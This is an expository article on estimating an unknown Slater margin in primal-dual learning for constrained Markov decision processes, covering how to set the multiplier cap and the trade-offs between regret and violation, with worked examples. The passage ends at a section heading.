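# Estimating an unknown Slater margin in primal-dual constrained reinforcement learning

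## The constrained learning problem and where the margin enters

In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) works out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many applications add limits. A bidding program in ad auctions has a budget, and a self-driving car must not hit anything. Since Eitan Altman's 1999 book, researchers have usually modelled such problems as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). A CMDP is a sequential decision problem in which a policy must earn as much expected reward as possible while keeping one or more expected costs below fixed limits.

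Primal-dual methods are a common way to learn in a CMDP. They assign a penalty weight to each limit, train the learner to maximise reward minus the weighted penalties, and raise or lower the weights according to the observed costs. Most also cap the weights. A sensible cap depends on the Slater margin, the largest amount by which a single policy can satisfy all the limits at once, but this margin is rarely known. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi et al., 2024) calls the assumption that it is known "unreasonable in practice".

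### The decision problem

An episodic CMDP runs for T episodes of L steps each. At every step the learner is in one of finitely many states x, picks one of finitely many actions a, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and incurs one or more costs. The environment then moves to a new state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a), which the learner does not know at the start. A policy π gives a probability for each action in each state, and the learner commits to a policy πₜ before episode t begins. Constraint i limits the expected total cost of an episode to αᵢ.

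A policy π has expected total reward r(π) per episode and cost excess eᵢ(π), which is its expected total cost minus αᵢ. A negative excess is slack. A policy is feasible if none of its excesses is positive, and OPT is the highest r(π) of any feasible policy.

Both r(π) and eᵢ(π) are nonlinear in π, because actions early in an episode affect which states come later. They are linear in the occupancy measure, which is the table of probabilities q(x, a) that an episode under π visits state x and takes action a there (with each state copied once per time step, so that no episode visits it twice). Expected reward is the sum of reward times q(x, a) over all states and actions, and expected cost is computed the same way. Finding the best feasible policy is therefore a linear program over occupancy measures, and dividing q(x, a) in the solution by the total probability of reaching x recovers the policy.

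Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give two reasons not to solve the linear program directly. It requires explicit transition probabilities, and it scales badly with the number of states and actions. They also note that to average several policies, one must average their occupancy measures, which means drawing one policy at random at the start and keeping it throughout. Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives a different result.

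### The two-action example

The smallest interesting CMDP has one state, one step and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 0.6, and action B has reward 0 and cost 0.2. The cost limit is 0.3. The rewards and costs are expected values, which the learner does not know in advance.

A policy here is a single number p, the probability of playing A. Its value is p and its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.4p, which stays within 0.3 as long as p is at most 0.25. So the best feasible policy plays A a quarter of the time, and OPT = 0.25.

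### Regret and violation

Regret is the total reward the learner loses relative to the best feasible policy: T · OPT minus the sum of r(πₜ) over all episodes. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

Two measures of constraint violation are in use, and they can differ greatly. Signed violation sums eᵢ(πₜ) over all episodes and takes the worst constraint, so strictly safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. Positive violation sums max{0, eᵢ(πₜ)}, which prevents this cancellation. In the two-action example, suppose a learner plays pure A in every fourth episode and pure B in the rest. Each A episode exceeds the limit by 0.3, and each B episode falls 0.1 below it. Over 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is zero and the positive violation is 75. A learner that plays the mixture p = 0.25 in every episode takes each action as often on average as the first learner,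 but has zero violation by both measures.

The right measure of constraint violation depends on the application. Letting safe episodes cancel out violations is fine for an advertising budget. It makes no sense for driving, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, because avoiding a collision today does not undo last week's crash.

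### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual loop

The price on the constraint is the multiplier λ ≥ 0, also called the dual variable. With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = r(π) − λ · e(π).

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and L includes the sum of the penalties. For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward. The maximum, D(λ), is never below OPT, because a feasible policy incurs no net penalty. If some policy satisfies every constraint strictly (Slater's condition), then strong duality holds, meaning that D(λ*) = OPT for some multiplier λ*.

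In the two-action example, A scores 1 − 0.3λ and B scores 0.1λ. D(λ) is the larger of the two, and its minimum is D = 0.25 at λ* = 2.5, where the two scores are equal. The multiplier λ* is an exchange rate between reward and cost. Loosening the limit from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the best value from 0.25 to 0.275, which is 2.5 units of reward per unit of cost.

Knowing λ* would not be enough to find the right mixture, though. At λ = 2.5 the two actions tie, so every mixture of them maximises the Lagrangian, including always playing A. The right mixture has to come from repeatedly updating the policy and λ in response to each other. One round goes as follows.

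1. The learner plays πₜ and observes rewards and costs.
2. It updates the policy, using as its payoff the reward minus λₜ times the cost excess.
3. It updates the multiplier to λₜ + η · e(πₜ), where η is a step size, and clips the result to the interval [0, C].

C is the projection radius, which caps the multiplier λ. The reward does not appear in step 3 because it does not depend on λ.

Step 2 can take many forms. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a natural policy gradient in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. When the policy is a table, their step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of how much better than average that action scores on the Lagrangian, then renormalises. Older methods fully solved the modified problem for every new λ. Chen and colleagues show that a single policy update per λ achieves the same rate of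 convergence, up to a logarithmic factor.

This run of the two-action example uses η = 0.5, starts at λ = 0, and assumes for simplicity that the learner always plays the action with the higher payoff. The learner plays A at first, and each play raises λ by 0.15. After 17 rounds λ has reached 2.55 and B has the higher payoff. Each play of B lowers λ by 0.05, so three plays of B undo one play of A. λ therefore stays near 2.5 only if the learner plays A about a quarter of the time, which is the optimal mixture. Before it reaches this mixture, the learner exceeds the limit by a total of 5.1 over the first 17 rounds.

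The multiplier λ also bounds the cumulative signed violation. If λ starts at zero and the cap never binds, the violation so far is at most λ/η, because clipping at zero can only increase λ. With η of order 1/√T, a bounded multiplier therefore keeps the violation to at most order √T. This guarantee no longer holds once the cap binds.

### Why the loop works, and what the cap does in the proof

Theorists treat the policy update and the multiplier update as two regret minimisers playing against each other. A regret minimiser is an online learning algorithm whose total loss stays close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It puts out a choice, receives a payoff, and repeats. Online gradient descent and the multiplicative update above are both examples, and good ones have regret of order √T. (Some procedures need a weakly adaptive one, whose regret is small on every interval of rounds.)

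The policy player's total payoff is at least T · OPT minus its regret, because the best feasible policy never incurs a net penalty. The multiplier player's total payoff, the sum of λₜ · e(πₜ), is at least the negative of its regret, because always choosing λ = 0 would give zero. Adding these two bounds cancels the penalty terms and gives the regret bound: the reward lost relative to the best feasible policy is at most the sum of the two players' regrets.

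A regret minimiser's guarantee scales with the range of payoffs it may face, which depends here on the multiplier's cap, C. With rewards in [0, 1] and cost excess in [−1, 1], the policy player's payoffs lie between −C and 1 + C, so its regret bound grows in proportion to 1 + 2C. A high cap therefore loosens the bound, but a cap below λ* prevents the multiplier from reaching its optimal value.

### Two margins

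The Slater margin ρ is the largest slack that any policy can leave on its tightest constraint, regardless of reward.

ρ = max over π of min over i of (−eᵢ(π)).

In the two-action example a policy leaves slack of 0.1 − 0.4p. The most cautious policy is pure B, so ρ = 0.1.

The baseline margin d differs from ρ, though papers have not always distinguished the two. Zuo and Stradi (2026) define both in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Their learner receives in advance one strictly feasible policy and upper bounds βᵢ on its expected costs, and d is the smallest αᵢ − βᵢ, so d ≤ ρ. The gap can be large because the policy may satisfy the constraints by much less than ρ, or because the bounds on its costs may be loose. For example, if the learner is given the policy that plays A one time in five, the policy's cost is 0.28 and d is at most 0.02, a fifth of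 ρ.

It is often realistic to know d. Stradi and colleagues mention "do-nothing" policies that break no constraint, and Ding and colleagues likewise consider prior knowledge of a strictly feasible policy to be common. But knowing a safe policy reveals little about the safest possible one. The distinction matters because a learner that must satisfy the constraints in every episode cannot in general achieve sublinear regret unless it starts with some such knowledge, a result that Stradi and colleagues take from earlier work on bandits.

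### From the margin to the cap

The link between margin and multiplier is short enough to derive in full. Let π̄ be any policy that satisfies the constraint with margin δ > 0. D(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, so it is at least what π̄ scores:

OPT = D(λ*) ≥ r(π̄) − λ* · e(π̄) ≥ r(π̄) + λ* · δ.

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (OPT − r(π̄)) / δ.

With several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers. In the two-action example, the policy that always plays B gives a bound of (0.25 − 0)/0.1 = 2.5, which equals λ*. The policy that plays A with probability 0.2 gives the same bound, (0.25 − 0.2)/0.02 = 2.5. The bound is exact here because the example is linear, but in larger problems it will usually exceed the true value.

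A learner cannot use the bound in this form because it does not know OPT. It can replace the numerator with the largest possible reward, 1, which gives the crude bound λ* ≤ 1/δ. This bound is tightest for the policy with the largest margin, ρ, which is how ρ enters the algorithm. In the example, 1/ρ = 10, four times the true λ*. If the learner has only d = 0.02, the crude bound is 50, which is still valid but twenty times the true λ*.

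Published algorithms take their caps from this bound, usually with something added.

- Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, prove that strong duality survives when the multipliers may sum to no more than 1/ρ. Their algorithm itself takes a lower bound on ρ as input and works with half of it, which doubles the cap.
- Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, clip to [0, 2/δ], where δ is the margin of some strictly feasible policy in their class. In the example, with δ = ρ, that is a cap of 20.
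- Chen and colleagues use an upper bound on the size of λ* plus a slack constant.

Ding and colleagues set C above λ* so that they can turn a bound on the combined error into a bound on the violation. A policy that exceeds the limit by v can beat OPT by at most λ* · v. If the analysis shows that the combined error, OPT − r(π) + C · v, is at most ε, then (C − λ*) · v is also at most ε. When C is at least 2λ*, it follows that v is at most 2ε/C. When C equals λ*, the argument gives no bound on v.

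Bai and colleagues work with general parameterised policies, such as neural networks, for which strong duality can fail. The crude bound still holds, provided only that the policy class contains a policy with margin δ. Since λ* minimises D, D(λ*) is at most D(0), which is the best reward without any constraint and is at most 1.

The margin also affects algorithms that are not primal-dual. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T must have a regret bound that depends on ρ, and in the settings they study the lower bound on regret is of order √T/ρ.

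### Scaling conventions

A margin of 0.1 can mean very different things in different papers because they measure cost on different scales. Castiglioni and colleagues measure cost excess per round, in [−1, 1], so ρ is at most 1. Zuo and Stradi, like Stradi and colleagues, sum costs over an episode of L steps and allow limits in [0, L], so ρ can be as large as L. Germano and colleagues subtract the limit from the cost at each step, which changes how the formulas look but not the margin, which also ranges from 0 to L. Dividing an episode-scale margin by L converts it to the round scale.

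| Setting | Largest possible margin | Crude bound on λ* | Per-round margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per round (Castiglioni and colleagues) | 1 | 1/ρ | ρ |
| Episodes of L steps (Zuo and Stradi) | L | L/ρ | ρ/L |
| Discounted by γ per step (Ding and colleagues) | 1/(1 − γ) | 1/((1 − γ)ρ) | (1 − γ)ρ |
| Long-run average per step (Bai and colleagues) | 1 | 1/ρ | ρ |

The multiplier is a rate of exchange between reward and cost, so it does not change when both shrink by the same factor. If the costs alone shrink by a factor of L, the multiplier grows by the same factor.

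Confusing the two scales can reverse a comparison between regret bounds. With episodes of 100 steps and ρ = 5, 1/ρ is 0.2 and 1/ρ² is 0.04 on the episode scale, so a bound with 1/ρ² looks better than one with 1/ρ. On the round scale the margin is 0.05, and the same two expressions are 20 and 400. More generally, Zuo and Stradi point out that L/ρ is always at least 1, so comparing linear and quadratic dependence on the margin requires counting the factors of L as well. The two-action example has L = 1, so both conventions agree on it.

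### Stochastic and adversarial constraints

So far, we have assumed that costs have fixed expected values. This holds under stochastic constraints, where each episode's costs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Under adversarial constraints, an opponent may choose each episode's costs arbitrarily, knowing what the learner did before. Rewards can also be stochastic or adversarial, independently of the constraints, but this does not affect ρ, which involves only the costs.

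The margin needs a stricter definition when constraints are adversarial. Castiglioni and colleagues, and later Germano and colleagues, take the minimum over episodes as well as over constraints, so a single policy must leave slack of ρ in every episode. Even when ρ is positive, the guarantees are much weaker. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu showed in 2009 that no learner can in general keep both regret and violation sublinear in this setting. Castiglioni and colleagues instead guarantee sublinear violation and a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward (one eleventh when ρ = 0.1), up to a term of order √T.

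Whether the constraints are stochastic or adversarial also affects whether the margin can be measured. Under stochastic constraints, early episodes are representative of later ones, and Castiglioni and colleagues can compute a usable lower bound on ρ from about √T rounds of data. They rule this out under adversarial constraints. Suppose that the cost of B in the two-action example is 0.2 for the first nine tenths of the run and 0.29 afterwards. The margin for the whole run is 0.01, but even all the data from the first nine tenths would give a margin of 0.1.

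## What a wrong radius costs, and how to set one without data

A learner that does not know the margin ρ must still choose a projection radius C, and setting C too low is much worse than setting it too high. If the learner overestimates ρ, C may fall below λ*, in which case the learner violates the constraint for as long as it runs. Underestimating ρ makes C larger than necessary, which increases the regret bound.

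### A radius below λ*

Suppose the learner in the two-action example caps the multiplier at C = 2, below λ* = 2.5. It plays A at first, and each play raises λ until it reaches the cap and stays there. At λ = 2, action A scores 0.4 and action B scores 0.2, so A is still the best response. The learner therefore plays A in every episode and exceeds the limit by 0.3 each time. After 1,000 episodes the violation is 300 by either measure, and it keeps growing in proportion to T.

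Always playing A earns 1 per episode against an OPT of 0.25, so regret over those 1,000 episodes is −750, and someone who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong. The symptom is a multiplier that stays at its cap while the average cost stays above the limit.

A policy player that learns gradually does no better in the long run. For every λ up to 2, A scores at least 0.2 more than B, so each play of B adds at least 0.2 to the player's regret against always playing A. If that regret is at most R, the player chooses B at most 5R times, and the violation is at least 0.3T − 2R. When R is of order √T, the 2R term soon becomes negligible compared with 0.3T.

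The same thing happens in any CMDP with one constraint. D(λ), the best Lagrangian score at λ, falls as λ rises towards λ*. Its slope is minus the cost excess of the best response, the policy that achieves this score, so below λ* the best response exceeds the limit. Setting C just below λ* doesn't reduce the two-action learner's violation. At C = 2.49, A still scores higher, 0.253 to 0.249, and the violation is still 0.3 per episode. In a larger CMDP the best response may change several times as λ rises, and its excess then shrinks in steps.

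### A radius above λ*

With C = 20 the multiplier can reach λ*, and the loop works as intended. But a larger cap widens the range of payoffs that the policy player must handle. This range is 1 + 2C, so it is 11 for a cap of 5 and 41 for a cap of 20. Castiglioni and colleagues rescale the payoffs to a standard range before the policy player learns from them. With a wider original range, rescaling shrinks the difference between a good and a bad action more, so the policy changes more slowly. Doubling C roughly doubles the regret bound, but the bound is still of order √T, so the average regret goes to zero.

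In a run that goes well, the multiplier never comes near a high cap. In the earlier run of the two-action example, where η was 0.5 and the learner always played the higher-scoring action, λ stayed below 2.7, so caps of 5, 20 and 200 would have produced the same run. A high cap does harm only through the step sizes, which the learner tunes for a multiplier as large as C even though the actual multiplier is about 2.5.

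### From Lagrangian error to violation

A radius barely above λ* does not give a useful guarantee either. To see why, take the two players' regret bounds again, but compare the multiplier player with one that always chooses C, where the earlier proof used λ = 0. Let π be the mixture that picks one of the T played policies at random, and let v be the amount by which π exceeds the limit (zero if it is feasible). Adding the two bounds gives

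OPT − r(π) + C · v ≤ G,

where G is the players' total regret divided by T. The left side is the combined error from which Ding and colleagues bound the violation. Since π can beat OPT by at most λ* · v, any C greater than λ* gives

v ≤ G / (C − λ*).

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves this lemma with a slightly longer argument that tracks how the best achievable reward changes with the limit.

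G grows with C, so we have to weigh the two effects together. The table shows their combined effect for the two-action example, assuming the players' total regret is (1 + 2C)√T. Real algorithms have different constants, but the tradeoff has the same shape.

| Radius C | Regret bound, in multiples of √T | Violation bound, in multiples of √T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | none (violation is 0.3T) |
| 2.6 | 6.2 | 62 |
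| 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 41 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 201 | 2.1 |

Raising C to 5, which is twice λ*, gives most of the benefit. Raising it further to 100 halves the violation bound but multiplies the regret bound by eighteen.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) shows the same trade-off in computing time. Its method solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each value of the multiplier and needs a number of multiplier updates proportional to C²(1 + 1/(C − λ*)²). For a one-step problem with λ* = 2.5 and a target error of 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 273,000 updates at C = 2.6, 11,600 at C = 5 and 161,000 at C = 20.

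The lemma bounds only the violation of the mixture π, which is the signed violation divided by T, so safe episodes can still cancel out unsafe ones. It also assumes that the rewards have fixed expected values. Under adversarial rewards, a learner that adapts as the rewards change can earn more than any single policy would have, and the bound on r(π) no longer applies to its total reward. Castiglioni and colleagues allow adversarial rewards, and their algorithm needs an extra phase to keep the violation down.

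### How accurate the margin estimate must be

The radius C should be at least about 2λ* but not many times larger. Since λ* is at most 1/ρ, a radius of 2/ρ̂ is large enough whenever the margin estimate ρ̂ does not exceed ρ. If ρ̂ is also at least ρ/2, the radius is at most 4/ρ, which is twice the radius that would be used if ρ were known exactly. More precision can therefore improve the regret bound by at most a factor of about two, so a lower bound on ρ that is correct to within a constant factor is nearly as useful as an accurate estimate.

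The halving rule of Castiglioni and colleagues provides this room by using a lower bound ρ̂ to set the radius to 2/ρ̂. They show that with a radius of 2/ρ, a policy that exceeds the limit by v scores at least v/ρ below OPT when the multiplier takes the worst value for that policy. With a radius of 1/ρ, there might be no such gap.

Vaswani and colleagues also write their algorithm as if the margin were known, then show that an estimate within a factor of two is enough. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their estimation procedure needs no more simulator queries than learning a policy with zero violation. For a one-step problem with a target error of 0.1, it needs about a hundredth as many, ignoring constant factors.

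In the two-action example, a large overestimate of ρ would do no harm, because λ* happens to be only a quarter of 1/ρ. With C = 2/ρ̂, the radius stays above 2.5 for any ρ̂ below 0.8, which is eight times the true margin. But λ* can be much closer to 1/ρ, and the learner has no way to check. If the cost of A were 0.31 instead of 0.6, ρ would still be 0.1 but λ* would be 9.1, and overestimating ρ by more than a factor of 2.2 would make the radius smaller than λ*.

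### A floor that depends on the length of the run

The simplest default uses no information about the margin at all. Castiglioni and colleagues compute a working margin

ρ̃ = max{ρ̂/2, T^(−1/4)}

and set C = 1/ρ̃. A learner that knows nothing can enter ρ̂ = 0, which is always a valid lower bound. The algorithm then treats the margin as T^(−1/4), even if the true margin is smaller or zero.

It is not obvious that this should work, since nothing ensures that T^(1/4) exceeds λ*. The lemma above is of no use when it does not. But the inequality it started from, OPT − r(π) + C · v ≤ G, never used the margin, and it gives a weaker bound on its own. Rewards lie in [0, 1], so r(π) exceeds OPT by at most 1, and therefore

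v ≤ (1 + G) / C.

Over T episodes this allows a violation of about T/C, plus a term of order √T. Regret is of order C√T. A larger radius C lowers T/C and raises C√T. The two are equal when C = T^(1/4), which makes violation and regret both of order T^(3/4).

In a variant of the two-action example, the cap is too low but the damage is limited. Suppose B has a cost of exactly 0.3, the limit, and A has a cost of 0.33. The margin is zero, the only feasible policy is to play B always, and λ* is 33.3. With T = 1,000,000, the floor gives C = 31.6, which is below λ*. At the cap, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0, so the learner plays A in every episode. But each play exceeds the limit by only 0.03, so the total violation is 30,000, just under T^(3/4) = 31,623. If A exceeded the limit by 0.04, λ* would drop to 25 and the cap would be high enough. A radius of C can fail only where the violation is at most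 about 1/C per episode.

The argument so far assumes fixed expected rewards. Castiglioni and colleagues prove the same order of growth for adversarial rewards with stochastic constraints, using two phases.

1. In the play phase, the learner runs the usual primal-dual loop. It stops at the first episode t at which the violation so far exceeds (T − t)ρ̃ plus an allowance of order √T/ρ̃.
2. In the recovery phase, it drops the reward and tries only to satisfy the constraints, until the run ends.

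Each recovery episode reduces the violation by about ρ. If ρ̃ is at most ρ, the remaining T − t episodes can cancel the accumulated violation of (T − t)ρ̃, leaving only the allowance. If ρ is zero, the recovery phase cannot reduce the violation, but it adds no more than order √T. The total violation is then at most about Tρ̃ + √T/ρ̃. Setting ρ̃ = T^(−1/4) makes both terms T^(3/4), as is the regret bound, which is also of order √T/ρ̃. Castiglioni and colleagues chose the exponent to minimise the larger of regret and violation.

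The regret bound still holds if the learner gives up on reward partway through the run, because it has already earned enough extra reward to offset the later loss. When it stops pursuing reward, its total violation is at least ρ̃ times the number of remaining episodes. The multiplier player can impose a penalty of up to 1/ρ̃ per unit of violation, so, up to regret terms, the policy player has incurred a penalty of at least 1 for each remaining episode. Its payoff after penalties was still about as good as that of the best feasible policy, so its reward must have been higher by the same amount. Afterwards, it can lose at most 1 per episode. When the rewards are also stochastic, the algorithm never enters the recovery phase, with high probability.

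In the two-action example with T = 1,000,000, the floor gives a radius of 31.6. A learner that knows ρ = 0.1 uses half that margin, 0.05, and gets a radius of 20. The payoff range is 64 with the floor and 41 with the known margin, so not knowing the margin raises this part of the regret bound by 57%. The size of the increase depends on the length of the run.

| Episodes T | Floor T^(−1/4) | Radius with ρ̂ = 0 | Radius with ρ̂ = 0.1 | Ratio of payoff ranges |
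|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 31.6 | 20 | 1.57 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 4.9 |

For runs of up to 160,000 episodes, the floor is at least half the margin, so the algorithm behaves identically whether or not it is given ρ = 0.1. Estimating a margin of this size therefore doesn't help this algorithm on such runs. As runs get longer, the floor falls further below the true margin and an estimate becomes more useful.

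These bounds describe growth rates and don't predict the violation in a particular run. At T = 1,000,000, with ρ̂ = 0.1 and a 5% failure probability, the violation bound that Castiglioni and colleagues prove exceeds one million, which no learner's violation could do because the excess per episode is at most 1.

The floor also has no proven guarantee under adversarial constraints. In that setting, Castiglioni and colleagues require a true lower bound ρ̂ of at least 2T^(−1/4), which is 0.063 for a million episodes.

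### Tolerating a small violation

A learner can also avoid estimating the margin by loosening the limit slightly. If a violation of ε per episode is acceptable, the learner can raise the limit by some τ below ε and solve the loosened problem. Any policy that was feasible before now has slack of at least τ, so the new problem has a margin of at least τ, whatever ρ was. The optimal multiplier of a one-step problem is then at most 1/τ, which is known because τ is chosen.

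In the two-action example with ε = 0.1, the learner might raise the limit by τ = 0.05, from 0.3 to 0.35. This increases the margin from 0.1 to 0.15. If B's cost were 0.3, the margin would still be 0.05. A radius of 2/τ = 40 is safe in both cases.

Vaswani and colleagues call this requirement relaxed feasibility. The learner must return a policy whose reward is within ε of OPT and whose violation is at most ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may fall short by up to ε, but the violation must be zero. They study discounted problems in which the learner can use a simulator to sample the next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, builds a model from them, and runs a primal-dual loop on the model. For relaxed feasibility, they loosen the limit by 3ε/8 and set the radius to 6.4/(ε(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor.

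Liu and colleagues do not assume a simulator, so the learner collects data by running episodes. Before each episode, it runs a primal-dual loop on its current model. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the rewards of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their costs. It re-estimates the model only when visits to some state-action pair have doubled. Under relaxed feasibility, Liu and colleagues loosen the limit by ε/2 and use a radius of order L/ε, where L is the number of steps in an episode.

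The table gives how much data each method requires, omitting logarithmic factors. n is the number of state-action pairs, and ε and ρ are on the scale of a whole episode or discounted run.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator (queries) | n / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | n / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) |
| Episodes of L steps, no simulator (episodes) | nL³ / ε² | nL⁵ / (ε²ρ²) |

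Neither bound in the relaxed column depends on the margin. Both match the best possible bound for problems with no constraint, so a learner that may violate the constraint by up to ε needs about as much data as one that ignores it.

A large radius still has drawbacks. Both methods update the multiplier on a learned model, where an update takes computing time but no new data, and the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴ under relaxed feasibility. In a loop that learns directly from episodes, each update uses an episode, and the regret bound again depends on the radius. In the two-action example with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, 2/τ is 400 and the payoff range is 801, about twenty times the range for a learner that knows ρ and uses C = 20.

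For such a loop, tolerating a violation has much the same effect as using the T^(−1/4) floor. A tolerance of T^(−1/4) per episode requires a radius of order T^(1/4) and allows a total violation of T^(3/4). The floor suits a user with no particular tolerance in mind, but a user who can name an acceptable violation can set the radius directly from it. If that tolerance is generous, the radius will be smaller than the floor's.

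### Requiring zero violation

Neither default achieves strict feasibility, which takes much more data when the margin is small. In both rows of the table, the strict bound is larger than the relaxed one by a factor of 1 over the square of the per-round margin. With a per-round margin of 0.1, strict feasibility takes 100 times as much data.

The extra cost comes from measuring the constraint more precisely. To be sure of satisfying a limit that it can check only approximately, the learner has to aim below it by at least its measurement error Δ. Tightening a limit by Δ lowers the best reward by up to Δ/ρ in a one-step problem. If the learner may lose at most ε = 0.05 of reward and ρ is 0.1, it can afford a Δ of only 0.005. Measurement error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reaching 0.005 instead of 0.05 takes 100 times as many samples. (In the two-action example the actual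 loss is 2.5Δ, so Δ could be as large as 0.02, but a learner that does not know λ* cannot rely on this.)

Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm, with or without multipliers, can do substantially better in the worst case. Their own algorithm uses ρ twice, to tighten the limit by an amount proportional to ερ and to set a radius of 8/(ρ(1 − γ)). Liu and colleagues need the margin only for strict feasibility, where they use it to set the same two quantities. Their bound matches Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound once the discount factor is translated into an episode length.

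Strict feasibility in this sense does not mean safety during learning. Liu and colleagues return a policy chosen at random from those used across all the learner's episodes, and only the average has to satisfy the limit. Early episodes can violate the limit as long as later ones, which aim at the tightened limit, compensate.

A learner that has a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment also needs a margin. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) shows that no such learner can guarantee zero violation unless some policy satisfies the constraints strictly. The paper's algorithm assumes a known lower bound on the per-round margin and sets the radius to 8 divided by that bound. With a bound of 0.1, as in the two-action example, the radius is 80, which is 32 times λ*.

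## Estimating the margin in a first phase of fixed length

When the costs are stochastic, the learner can estimate the margin ρ before it starts to pursue reward. In Algorithm 3 of Castiglioni et al., the learner spends the first √T rounds looking for the most cautious policy, records how much slack it achieved, and subtracts an allowance for chance. The main algorithm then sets its radius from the resulting estimate, ρ̂. On long enough runs, ρ̂ lies between ρ/2 and ρ with high probability. For the two-action example, though, the proof applies only to runs of more than a hundred billion rounds.

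### The constraint-only game

To find ρ, the learner must find the policy that leaves the most slack on its tightest constraint. With one constraint, it can do this by minimising cost, but with several there is no single cost to minimise because the tightest constraint depends on the policy.

Suppose there are two constraints and two actions, X and Y. X leaves slack of 0.3 on one constraint and violates the other by 0.1, while Y does the reverse. Neither action is feasible alone. A policy that plays each action half the time leaves slack of 0.1 on both constraints, and no policy leaves more slack on both, so ρ = 0.1.

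The constraint-only game finds such mixtures by running the primal-dual loop without the reward. The policy player tries to minimise a weighted sum of the cost excesses, and the multiplier player moves weight towards the constraint with the largest excess. If the policy player plays X too often, the constraint that X violates gains weight until Y gives a lower weighted sum.

This game has no reward term, so only the relative size of the weights matters, and they always sum to 1. The game therefore needs no projection radius, and the learner can play it without knowing the margin it is trying to estimate. With a single constraint, the weight is always 1, so the multiplier player has nothing to decide.

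### The algorithm, line by line

Algorithm 3 takes the run length T, the first-phase length T₀ and a failure probability δ. In a CMDP, each round is one episode, and costs are scaled so that the excess lies in [−1, 1].

1. Create a policy player for payoffs in [−1, 1], using a regret minimiser whose bound fails with probability at most δ.
2. Create a multiplier player that chooses non-negative weights summing to 1.
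3. For T₀ rounds, let the two play the constraint-only game.
4. Add up the observed excesses of each constraint over these rounds, and let S be the largest of the totals.
5. Set ρ̂ = −(S + E)/T₀, where E is the confidence term defined below.
6. Run the main algorithm for the remaining T − T₀ rounds with ρ̂ as its lower bound on the margin.

With m constraints, the confidence term is

E = √(8T₀ · ln(18mT₀²/δ)).

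It bounds how far an observed total can be from its expected value. The main algorithm creates new players when it starts, so it keeps only ρ̂ from the first phase.

### Why the estimate is not too high

Lemma 8.1 of the paper states that ρ̂ is at most ρ with probability at least 1 − δ. The mixture that picks one of the T₀ played policies at random has expected slack at most ρ on its tightest constraint, because no policy has more. Over the whole phase, the expected slack on that constraint is therefore at most T₀ρ, and the observed slack is at most T₀ρ + E. Subtracting E and dividing by T₀ gives ρ̂ ≤ ρ.

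This argument holds even if neither player learns anything. A learner that chose its actions at random would also get a valid lower bound, though probably a useless one. Poor learning can only lower the estimate, and underestimating the margin is safe.

### Why the estimate is not too low

The other direction uses the players' regret bounds. Let R₁ be the policy player's regret bound over the phase for payoffs in [0, 1], and R₂ the multiplier player's. Let π° be the policy that achieves the margin ρ. The proof of Lemma 8.4 bounds S from above in three steps.

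- The multiplier player could have put all its weight on the constraint with the largest total excess. So S is at most the weighted excess that the learner actually incurred, plus R₂.
- The policy player could have played π° throughout. So the weighted excess it incurred is at most what π° would have incurred under the same weights, plus 2R₁. (The 2 appears because the payoffs span an interval of length 2.)
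- π° leaves expected slack of at least ρ on every constraint, and therefore on any weighted average of them. So its weighted excess is at most −T₀ρ + E.

Putting these together gives S ≤ −T₀ρ + E + 2R₁ + R₂, and therefore

ρ̂ ≥ ρ − (2E + 2R₁ + R₂)/T₀.

The paper's Condition 8.2 requires the subtracted term to be at most ρ/2. When it is, ρ̂ is at least ρ/2, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With standard regret minimisers, E, R₁ and R₂ all grow as √T₀ up to logarithmic factors. The error in the estimate therefore shrinks as 1/√T₀, which is T^(−1/4) when T₀ = √T, and the condition holds once ρ is well above T^(−1/4). (The paper's running text gives the error as T^(1/4). This is a misprint, since an error that large would exceed any margin.)

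The main algorithm halves ρ̂ before using it, so its working margin is at least ρ/4 and its radius is at most 4/ρ. In the two-action example, the radius is therefore at most 40, compared with 20 for a learner given ρ = 0.1 directly. Regret and violation are still of order √T/ρ. However, the failure probabilities add up, so with δ = 0.05 the two lemmas and the main algorithm's own guarantee all hold with probability at least 0.8.

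### Why √T rounds

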